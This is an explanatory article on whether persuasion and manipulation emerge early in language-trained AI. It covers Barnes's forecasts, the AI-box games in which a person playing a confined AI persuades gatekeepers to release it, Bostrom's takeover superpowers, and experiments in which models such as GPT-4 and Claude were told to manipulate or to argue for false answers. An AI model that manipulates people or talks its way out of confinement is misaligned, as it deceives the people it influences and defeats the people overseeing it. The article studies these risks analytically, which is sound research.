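# Persuasion and manipulation as an early skill of AI trained on language

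## The claim and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Advertisers, lawyers and friends do it, and now language models such as ChatGPT and Claude do too. Language models are AI systems trained to predict text, and they usually receive further training to act as assistants.

Some researchers who study the dangers of AI think persuasion and manipulation deserve attention because, in their view, an AI trained on human text learns them before it can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or work alone on a long project. Abilities like these, which could cause severe harm, are called dangerous capabilities. An AI that could persuade people but do none of these things could still act on the world through them, which an AI that never learned language could not do.

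That is really four statements:

1. The skill comes from training on language.
2. It arrives early, before other dangerous capabilities.
3. It works as a channel for manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as opposed to giving them reasons they can inspect.
4. Non-linguistic agents, meaning AI systems that act or plan without any training in human language, lack it.

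Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. A model could learn persuasion from text, but only after it had learned to hack. It could also learn to persuade early but do so only by presenting accurate facts, in which case it would be a stretch to call the skill a channel for manipulation. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that persuasion need not be verbal. The recommendation systems that choose which videos or posts people see can also change what they think, which counts against the idea that influencing people requires language.

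### Why training on text might teach persuasion

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Developers don't ask for persuasion at this stage, but people write a great deal to persuade each other, and a model that predicts the next line of a fundraising letter well has to capture something about how fundraising letters work. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list argument, rhetoric and emotional language among the things a model could learn to mimic this way. They add that a model is exposed to far more facts and points of view than any one person, which helps when an obscure fact answers someone's doubt. Since text is the model's normal output, it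 can use all of this without extra tools.

Text records attempts at persuasion much more often than it records their results. An advertisement, for example, doesn't include the number of readers who bought the product. Text does contain some information about success, because people copy and quote appeals that worked. But pretraining should mostly teach a model what persuasion looks like, and teach it much less about which kinds succeed.

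Post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, can supply what is missing. For instance, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers want the ratings to reward helpfulness, but Jones and Bergen argue that they reward seeming helpful, and an answer can seem helpful without being so when a rater cannot check it. Few raters could verify a claim that minimum wages increase inflation, so a plausible argument for it may score as well as a correct one. In effect, the model gets practice at convincing its raters.

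A developer could also reward a model directly for persuading people. Jones and Bergen compare this with programs that learned to play Go better than the people who built them, because training on results might produce ways of convincing people that no human ever demonstrated. Developers could easily collect these results from clicks, agreement in conversation, or other language models acting as judges, whose judgments of what is persuasive match human judgments fairly well.

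If the skill comes mainly from the training stage that uses human ratings, it is less closely tied to language. A robot with no language would also be under pressure to look good if it were rewarded whenever human observers approved of its work.

Burtell and Woodside give other reasons why AI might out-persuade people. A system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. It does not tire or lose patience, and it has no reputation to protect. It costs little to run, so an AI encouraging someone to exercise could check in as often as is useful, while a doctor might see the same person every few months. It can also take on a role, such as a mental health professional's, and gain more trust than it has earned.

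They also note reasons AI might be less persuasive. It has no body language and no first-hand experience, so its restaurant review, for example, means less because it can't taste food. Nobody knew whether the pressure to conform to those around us would carry over to a private chat with a machine. People also often distrust new technology, but they were unsure about this reason because people sometimes trust machines more than each other.

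Most of the advantages on this list, such as patience, low cost and the ability to make many drafts, come from AI running on computers and owe little to the content of its training text. So a finding that AI persuades better than people would not, by itself, show that it learned greater skill at persuasion from that text.

### The argument that persuasion comes early

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, examined in detail whether persuasive AI could start to shape society well before AI that plans strategically over long periods. By the latter she meant systems that can make general plans over months, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job. She drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman.

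Barnes's main reason for thinking so is that persuasion requires planning only over the minutes or hours of a conversation. Even if developers reward a model based on what the person believes several days later, that is much easier to learn than acting in the world over days to years. Feedback is also plentiful. Barnes calculated that with $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model and then report their opinions, which would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. The model can also imitate skilled human persuaders, so it doesn't have to learn persuasion from scratch.

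Persuasion is also profitable. Barnes put digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions, and she expected the entertainment industry to invest in lifelike avatars for its own purposes.

Barnes also guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of shared identity and sympathy. If it depended instead on careful reasoning or command of the facts, persuasion would probably improve alongside other abilities that need the same things, and its head start would shrink.

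She attached probabilities to three versions of the skill. Each is the chance that it becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress, at least a year before long-range strategic planning:

- 15% for "highly competent persuasion". People who know that they are talking to an AI, and that it may lie to them and show them fake videos, come away about half the time trusting it above other sources for the next few days.
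- 30% for a companion bot. After some months of free use, about half of people have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.
- 30% for an assistant bot. About half of people turn to it for advice, expect it to know more than their friends on questions they cannot check themselves, and let it filter their news.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but all three are below one half, so she thought each scenario was less likely than not to happen early. The scenarios are demanding tests, though. A model that shifts opinions by a few points in a single chat would pass none of them, so such a result can support the idea that some persuasive skill comes early without supporting her stronger scenarios.

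Her doubts start from evolution. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so we should not expect an untrusted party to find easy ways to change how people act in important matters. The results of deliberate attempts fit this. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control research, had little success. Canvassing in American politics seemed to have small effects at best, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda that Barnes found were around one or two percentage points of vote share, although people were often exposed to just minutes of television a week.

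The evolutionary argument is stronger for strangers and short encounters than for an assistant that someone has used every day for a year and found reliable. Barnes similarly replies that persuasion is limited by a shortage of personal attention, which AI could end. No campaign can give every voter hours of friendly conversation. A persuader can also succeed without converting anyone permanently in one sitting, if people trust it and come back before the effect wears off. To illustrate what a gifted talker can achieve with enough time, Barnes mentions the AI-box games, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk another person into letting it out.

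Overall, she judged the threat "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and seeks power to reach them. She notes that the comparison is loose because the two overlap. One could equally say that a quarter of alignment-failure disasters would involve society-wide persuasion. She thought manipulation would become one tool among many once AI could plan at a superhuman level.

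On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a social media post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and said that very strange outcomes might follow. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post, and *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported it for Fox News the following week. Altman gave no argument in the post, so it is little more than the opinion of a well-placed insider.

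Altman's forecast also requires a different test from Barnes's. Altman would be right even if an AI surpassed every human hacker first, then became a superhuman persuader, and reached superhuman general intelligence last. But the claim that persuasion precedes other dangerous capabilities would then be false, since hacking is one of them.

Two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman described a less dramatic worry to the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that if the whole world talks to one model, it may subtly convince people of something with no intention behind it. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", which is close to Barnes's evolutionary doubt.

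### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion, so an AI can be persuasive without being manipulative. The paper defines persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, and distinguishes it from coercion, such as a threat, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants false beliefs, but manipulation doesn't require it. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan is manipulating the friend, even if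 everything they say is true.

Jones and Bergen use nearly the same scheme. Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, but the broad sense suits experiments better, because a person or model told to change someone's mind will probably mix methods.

Many definitions also require manipulation to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often hiding the influencer's intentions, and as most dangerous when the target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. El-Sayed and colleagues note that one philosopher rejects this requirement and offers examples of open manipulation.

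Intent is a harder problem. A liar, in the ordinary sense, disbelieves a statement and wants someone else to believe it, but researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or wants at all. Jones and Bergen therefore define deception by its effect. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers when rewards or instructions favour them but gives false ones when rewards or instructions favour those. Burtell and Woodside don't require intent for persuasion either. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google had wanted him to believe that.

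These distinctions are hard to apply in an experiment. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. If the client joins a gym, it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded them. Jones and Bergen see "no bright line" in some cases, such as when a persuader uses only true facts but leaves out the inconvenient ones.

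Some tests do not separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of recent models, counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". It gives success rates of 82.6% for GPT-5.2 and 98.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models could have achieved these rates by giving only good reasons or by bullying and lying.

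*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is a more careful attempt. It reports nine studies of public policy, investing and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency.

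When explicitly instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet on public policy, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two versions changed people's beliefs or actions. The instructions did make a difference on a few measures in other areas, such as how often people reversed their preference between two health supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and maligning other groups with more. These correlations may partly reflect which participants prompted the model to use which tactics.

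The study compares more manipulation with less, so it doesn't show that manipulation adds little. The milder version of the model also had a hidden goal and argued only one side, so both versions were manipulating people under any definition based on concealed intentions. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief may reflect both kinds of influence.

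Asking participants whether the persuader misled them is not a reliable way to detect inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. The study found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and the participant's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

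### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, researchers measure a participant's opinion before and after a persuader, human or AI, tries to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues ask participants to rate their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, then take the average. If a participant answered 35, 40 and 51 about a charge for driving into a city centre, for example, her rating would be 42.

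Now suppose that 200 participants with an average rating of 42 talk to an AI that argues for the charge, and that their average afterwards is 54. It is tempting to credit the AI with all 12 points. But people drift when they answer the same question twice. They think it over, or answer carelessly, or try to please the researchers. So another 200 people, assigned at random and also averaging 42, have a control conversation, a chat on an unrelated topic such as gardening. Suppose that their average rises to 44. The effect of persuasion is then

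(54 − 42) − (44 − 42) = 10 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues apply the same logic with a statistical model that compares people with similar starting views and adjusts for the issue and other details.

The name "percentage-point effect" is slightly misleading, since the points are on a scale of agreement. An effect of 10 means that agreement moved by 10 points on average, not that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 while the rest didn't move. The average is the same in both cases, but for the question of manipulation, large shifts in a few people may matter more than small shifts in many.

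Whether 10 points is a lot depends partly on how widely opinions differ to begin with. The usual measure of that is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Take five people who rate the charge at 12, 32, 42, 52 and 72. The average is 42, and the distances from it are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30. Square them and the results add up to 2,000. Divide by five to get 400, and take the square root: the standard deviation is 20. (For a sample, statisticians divide by one less than the number of people, which hardly matters in large groups.)

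On a topic with that spread, a 10-point effect is half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it. On a topic that divides people more, with a standard deviation of 40, a 10-point effect is a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers can also use standard deviations to compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a seven-point scale.

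The result also depends partly on chance, because another 400 people would have given slightly different answers. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. If individual changes in the driving example also have a standard deviation of 20, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. If an interval includes zero, the persuasion may have had no effect.

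Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead. If 30 of 100 people in the comparison group end up on the persuader's side, and 40 of 100 do after talking to the AI, the odds are 30 to 70 (0.43) and 40 to 60 (0.67). Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.56. This result can be described as ten more people in every hundred or as 56% higher odds, though the second sounds much more alarming.

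The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Participants in the DeepMind comparison group read one-sided cards, so the ratios measure the effect of talking to the model beyond that of reading slanted material. Hackenburg and colleagues compare persuasion with a chat about a neutral topic. The same AI behavior could therefore look weakly persuasive by the DeepMind method and strongly persuasive by theirs.

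All of these figures are based on what people report, usually minutes after the conversation ends. Barnes worried in 2021 that people don't always believe what they say they believe, and that a view may fade before it affects anything they do. So some researchers ask again weeks or months later, or offer participants a petition to sign or a chance to give away part of their pay.

Researchers also measure what the persuader writes. One measure is the number of fact-checkable claims, which are statements that can be checked, whether or not they turn out to be true. Another is throughput, how much text a persuader can produce in a given time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the elite debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began answering in under a second. A comparison that doesn't control for this difference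 measures speed and skill together.

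## The AI-box games of 2002

In 2002, two decades before anyone could test a persuasive AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky pretended to be one. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with AI more intelligent than people. He kept meeting people who thought such an AI would be safe on a sealed computer, able only to exchange text with its builders. When he told them it would talk them into letting it out, they answered that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI himself.

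Yudkowsky's page on the games presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker cannot imagine anything that even a "transhuman" AI, one far more capable than any person, could say to change their mind. The other proposes a private text chat of at least two hours and promises $10 if the first speaker is not persuaded. The game therefore tests the claim that a person who has firmly resolved not to do something cannot be talked into it through text alone.

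### The rules

One person plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours, and the AI player can continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. If the gatekeeper never gives in, the AI player pays a sum the two agreed on beforehand.

The release must be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but can promise or threaten anything within the story, and can lie freely. The AI player controls much of what happens in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can hand one over, and both players must treat it as real. If the gatekeeper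 wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

Gatekeepers can't consult friends, but they can be illogical, drop out of character or reject every argument without giving a reason. These rules strongly favor the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky says the game isn't meant to be fair, because if the AI player has no chance of winning, that answers the question of whether an AI could talk its way out.

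Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), one of his replies to a mailing list, that people who read a transcript would decide they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

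He wrote most of these rules after the first two games, in which the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's rules anyway, and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The first two gatekeepers may not have known everything they were allowed to do.

### The results

Yudkowsky won the first two games, which he listed alongside his rules in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). Nathan Russell released him in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean released him in July with $20 at stake. Persuading McFadzean took more than two hours, and Yudkowsky estimated the total at about four.

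People then began to offer much larger stakes, up to $5,000. Yudkowsky played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. *AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, points out that his page on the games still lists only the two wins of 2002. It also quotes Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who held out. Wallace took the question of release seriously, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

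Others have repeated the game. In 2013 Tuxedage, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, described winning as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic (*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*). Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse other websites during the game. By the end of that year Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses. When asked afterwards whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after some thought it did not, and described the experience as a phase Tuxedage had induced.

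In early 2024 Datawitch, a software engineer playing the gatekeeper, lost to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had been certain that losing was impossible against anyone of roughly equal ability (*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, 2024). The AI player often fails, though. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

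### How much the games are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of his five games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his success rate. Even that wide interval assumes that his gatekeepers were a random sample of people, which they weren't. He played the early games only with people who wanted to confine superhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. That was sensible, since he wanted to test their claim. But they also belonged to a small community that discussed superhuman AI for pleasure, and such people may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion.

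Nobody measured how firmly the gatekeepers held their position before the games. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, asked what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI confined at all (Finney, 2002). He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so that readers could judge how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would propose it next time.

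The money may have mattered. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games and lost two of the three high-stakes ones, which suggests that people give in when it costs them little. But if three wins fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be wins three times in ten, so this could easily be luck. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game was Carl Shulman, whose ideas Barnes later drew on. By his own account, he intended to be indifferent to the stakes and curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. If Shulman's game is counted as low-stakes, Yudkowsky won all three low-stakes games and neither high-stakes one, which would happen by luck one time in ten. That is more suggestive, but it requires reclassifying a game after seeing the result.

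It isn't obvious which kind of game is more realistic. A $5,000 bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after being convinced that release would be good, and a real gatekeeper might have no such reason. But a real gatekeeper would be afraid of making a terrible mistake, while nobody playing against Yudkowsky thought he would destroy the world if they let him out.

The missing transcripts are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky gave the gatekeepers good reasons or manipulated them. His rules allowed both. Outsiders can't rule out cheating either. When someone on the mailing list objected that the AI player could lie about following the rules, Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and has to report the release personally. The AI player could therefore cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and, he wrote,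 "if you can get consent, that shows something in itself".

However, one reader of Datawitch's post suggested that the gatekeepers in these stories may have agreed to report a release because the story would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. That would still be persuasion, but it would work only because the AI player was human and the game had an audience. Yudkowsky has said that he used no special trick and did not violate the spirit of the experiment, and there is no evidence that he did either. SoundLogic's loss is somewhat better documented, because another LessWrong member read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

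The published games are also a biased sample, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as the gatekeeper and wondered how many others had won without reporting it. In 2013, Tuxedage thought that AI players had won only a handful of the many games played, and told gatekeepers that they should win by default.

### Whether one success is enough

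Defenders of the games reply that a high success rate wasn't needed, because a single release disproves the claim that no resolved person could be talked into releasing the AI. The results also count against the slightly weaker claim that this would almost never happen. If each gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving in, the probability of three or more releases in five games would be about 1 in 100,000. Unreported games don't explain the results, because Yudkowsky disclosed his losses as well as his wins.

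The calculation assumes that the gatekeepers reported honestly and that Yudkowsky won by the rules. If there is even a 1% chance that something else explains the wins, that explanation is far more likely than a run of luck with a 1-in-100,000 chance. So the calculation is a good reason to reject the 1% figure only for someone who already trusts the players. I think most readers who look at the record should trust them to some extent, since several people who lost had publicly predicted the opposite.

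A claim about one's own resistance is harder to refute. McFadzean pointed out before he played that Russell's release did not prove he could be persuaded too. McFadzean's own loss showed only that a person's confidence in their resistance is a poor guide to it, and Datawitch's loss 22 years later suggests the same.

Conceding the game was also different from releasing a dangerous AI, which the sceptics said they would never do. Russell, for example, gave up $10 and conceded to a man in a chat channel. Datawitch replies that the game is much easier to resist than the real thing, since the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours against someone who is not superintelligent. That is a fair reason to expect a real AI to be more persuasive than Ra, but it doesn't show how much harder people would resist if they believed that lives depended on it.

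In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a gaming forum, a contributor passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few get out that way. The comparison is imperfect because a persuaded guard usually can't free anyone alone, while the gatekeeper in the game can. Still, it suggests that success at the game would not carry over easily to people who, like prison guards, have something to lose.

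If the players' reports are honest, the games show that a skilled person can sometimes use a few hours of text to get someone to do what they had firmly said they would not do, at least when little is at stake.

### The older order of capabilities

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who predicts the escape concedes that a sealed computer might hold an AI less intelligent than a person. The speaker sees the danger as starting with an AI that "thinks both faster and better than a human". Such an AI would be persuasive because it was already superhuman in general, and it would be good at physics for the same reason.

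The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this picture its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers", or kinds of task at which an AI might vastly outperform people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. Bostrom thought an AI could use it to recruit human supporters, influence governments, or convince its gatekeepers to let it out.

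In Bostrom's main scenario, the AI first becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. It then improves itself rapidly, which gives it the other superpowers. He expected that an AI at the start of this process might resemble the stereotype of a nerd, good at mathematics and programming but lacking social skills. He allowed that an AI might have only one superpower, but his example was a system specialised in engineering rather than persuasion.

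The claim about language models puts persuasion at the other end of the sequence:

- **Older expectation:** skill at programming and AI research, then superhuman general intelligence, then persuasion along with the other superpowers.
- **Language-model claim:** persuasion learned from human text, then hacking and other dangerous capabilities, with superhuman general intelligence later still if it comes at all.

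In July 2002 Colin Hales, another member of the mailing list, objected that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been sealed in. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but noted that some people would suggest exposing the AI to the outside world during training and confining it afterwards. A language model resembles that case, since it can learn to persuade from human text before anyone talks to it.

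Persuasion also matters for a different reason in each sequence. The AI in the game needs a person only to release it, after which it is supposed to be able to do almost anything. An early persuader may already be talking freely to millions of people, but it would need them to do the things it can't. It could also be dangerous with much less skill than Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote of taking over a human mind, because a small effect on each of a million people can matter even if none of them does anything they had sworn not to do.

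The games give this newer claim some support. The winning persuaders were human, so talking someone out of a firm resolution does not always require superhuman intelligence. But Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and Ra could also plan months ahead, hold down jobs and learn new skills, so their wins don't show whether a system without those abilities could persuade people. Nobody could test that until there were machines that talked well but did much else badly.

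## GPT-4 against ordinary people in debates, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss almost any subject but could not work alone on a long project. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, matched it against members of the public in short online debates. They recruited 900 American adults between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

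### How a debate worked

Each participant first answered a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They then got an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, and one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The debate had four timed stages:

1. **Screening (1 minute).** Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue.
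2. **Opening (4 minutes).** Each side made its main arguments.
3. **Rebuttal (3 minutes).** Each side answered the other's arguments.
4. **Conclusion (3 minutes).** Each side replied to the rebuttal or repeated its case.

Afterwards participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI.

The researchers assigned sides at random, so someone who liked school uniforms might have to argue against them. They measured persuasion as movement towards the opponent's side. For participants who argued in favour, they subtracted each rating from 6, so a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. If a participant defended uniforms and her rating fell from 4 to 3, her score rose from 2 to 3.

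In half of the debates, one debater, either a person or GPT-4, could also see the other's survey answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. The opponent was a person or GPT-4, with or without the survey answers, and each of these four combinations had 150 debates.

No participant had a control conversation. Those in the comparison group debated a human who had no personal details about them, so the main results show how much more or less persuasive GPT-4 was than these human opponents, not how much it persuaded people.

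### What 81% higher odds means

When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without them (95% confidence interval, 26.0% to 160.7% higher). When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, but the interval runs from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so it may have had no advantage. People who had the details did slightly worse than people who didn't, though this could be chance. They had no extra time to read the details or think about how to use them.

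The news site DailyAI mistakenly reported that GPT-4 was 81.7% "more likely" to convince its opponent. That preliminary figure was an increase in odds. Suppose 50 of 100 people who debate a human end up on their opponent's side of neutral. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Raising them by 81% gives 1.81, or about 64 people in 100. GPT-4 would win over 14 more people, a 29% higher chance. An 81% higher chance would mean 91 people, and if the human opponents had won over 60, it would mean an impossible 109 out of 100.

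The percentage increase in odds is close to the percentage increase in chance only when an outcome is rare. If people convinced 5 participants in 100, the same odds ratio would mean that GPT-4 convinced about 9, a 74% higher chance.

Salvi and colleagues also reported that when GPT-4 with personal details and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure restates the odds ratio, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It leaves out ties, which are probably common on a five-point scale.

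In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on that scale. Most of this gap seems to come from the human debates. The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that participants who debated a person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal details moved 0.14 points towards it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they had to make their own case before they heard the other side. GPT-4 overcame that tendency, but the average shift towards it was still small.

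### The correction about personal details

The 2025 paper concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had these details, but its results with and without them could still have been close. The paper therefore needed to compare the two directly, and it reported a difference too large to put down to chance.

That was a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues reported that the odds were 48.7% higher with the details than without, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. They withdrew the claim that the study showed an advantage from personalisation, and much larger experiments have since found that personalisation adds little. If it adds nothing, the study measured GPT-4's advantage twice, and the best estimate lies between 22% and 81%.

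### Other explanations for GPT-4's advantage

Many of the human debaters had to defend a view they didn't hold, which may have made them argue half-heartedly. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at those who agreed with the side they were arguing, GPT-4 with personal details still came out ahead, with 122.8% higher odds. That group was small, and the interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%.

The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the people wrote longer texts, so GPT-4 didn't win by writing more. This makes the experiment a better test of skill than one in which the AI can write much more than its opponent.

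Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four. Those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent, perhaps because losing an argument to a machine is less embarrassing. Or they may have decided that arguments so good must have come from a machine. Adjusting for participants' guesses about their opponent lowered GPT-4's advantage only a little, to 70.2% higher odds.

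GPT-4's text contained more signs of logical and analytical thinking, while people told more stories and appealed more to trust and similarity. GPT-4's style looks more like rational persuasion than manipulation, but an analysis of style can't show whether its facts were true or whether it left out inconvenient ones.

### Single written arguments

Many other early tests used written arguments that the reader could not reply to. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published one in April 2024, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims were on topics few people have firm views about, such as AI companions and the ethics of space exploration. The human writers weren't experts, but Anthropic offered a bonus for the most persuasive writing.

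Anthropic compared small and large Claude models separately, and in both groups each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The human writers still scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Anthropic averaged each model's score over four sets of instructions, one of which allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Arguments written under that instruction were the most persuasive overall, so the average understates what a dishonest user could have achieved. The manipulative instructions in Google DeepMind's study made no such difference on public policy, but they listed tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear rather than allowing the model to make up evidence.

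As a check, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This rules out a lot of careless answering, but people who wanted to seem open-minded could still have reported changing their minds on topics like space ethics while answering the factual questions truthfully.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested the upward trend in persuasiveness on a larger scale, with 25,982 American adults and messages from 24 models of different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size added less than the one before. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, since successive generations of Claude differed in training as well as size.

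### Truth and lies in a paid quiz

Salvi's participants earned the same $3.15 whether or not they convinced anyone. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions, choosing between two answers and earning money for correct ones. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

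For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

The original title stated the result without conditions. The researchers then added a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and changed the title. The revised version, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, calls the AI's superiority "conditional rather than universal". Its results show how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer:

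| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| People | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusion questions only | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| People, same kinds of question | 89.8% | 28.2% |

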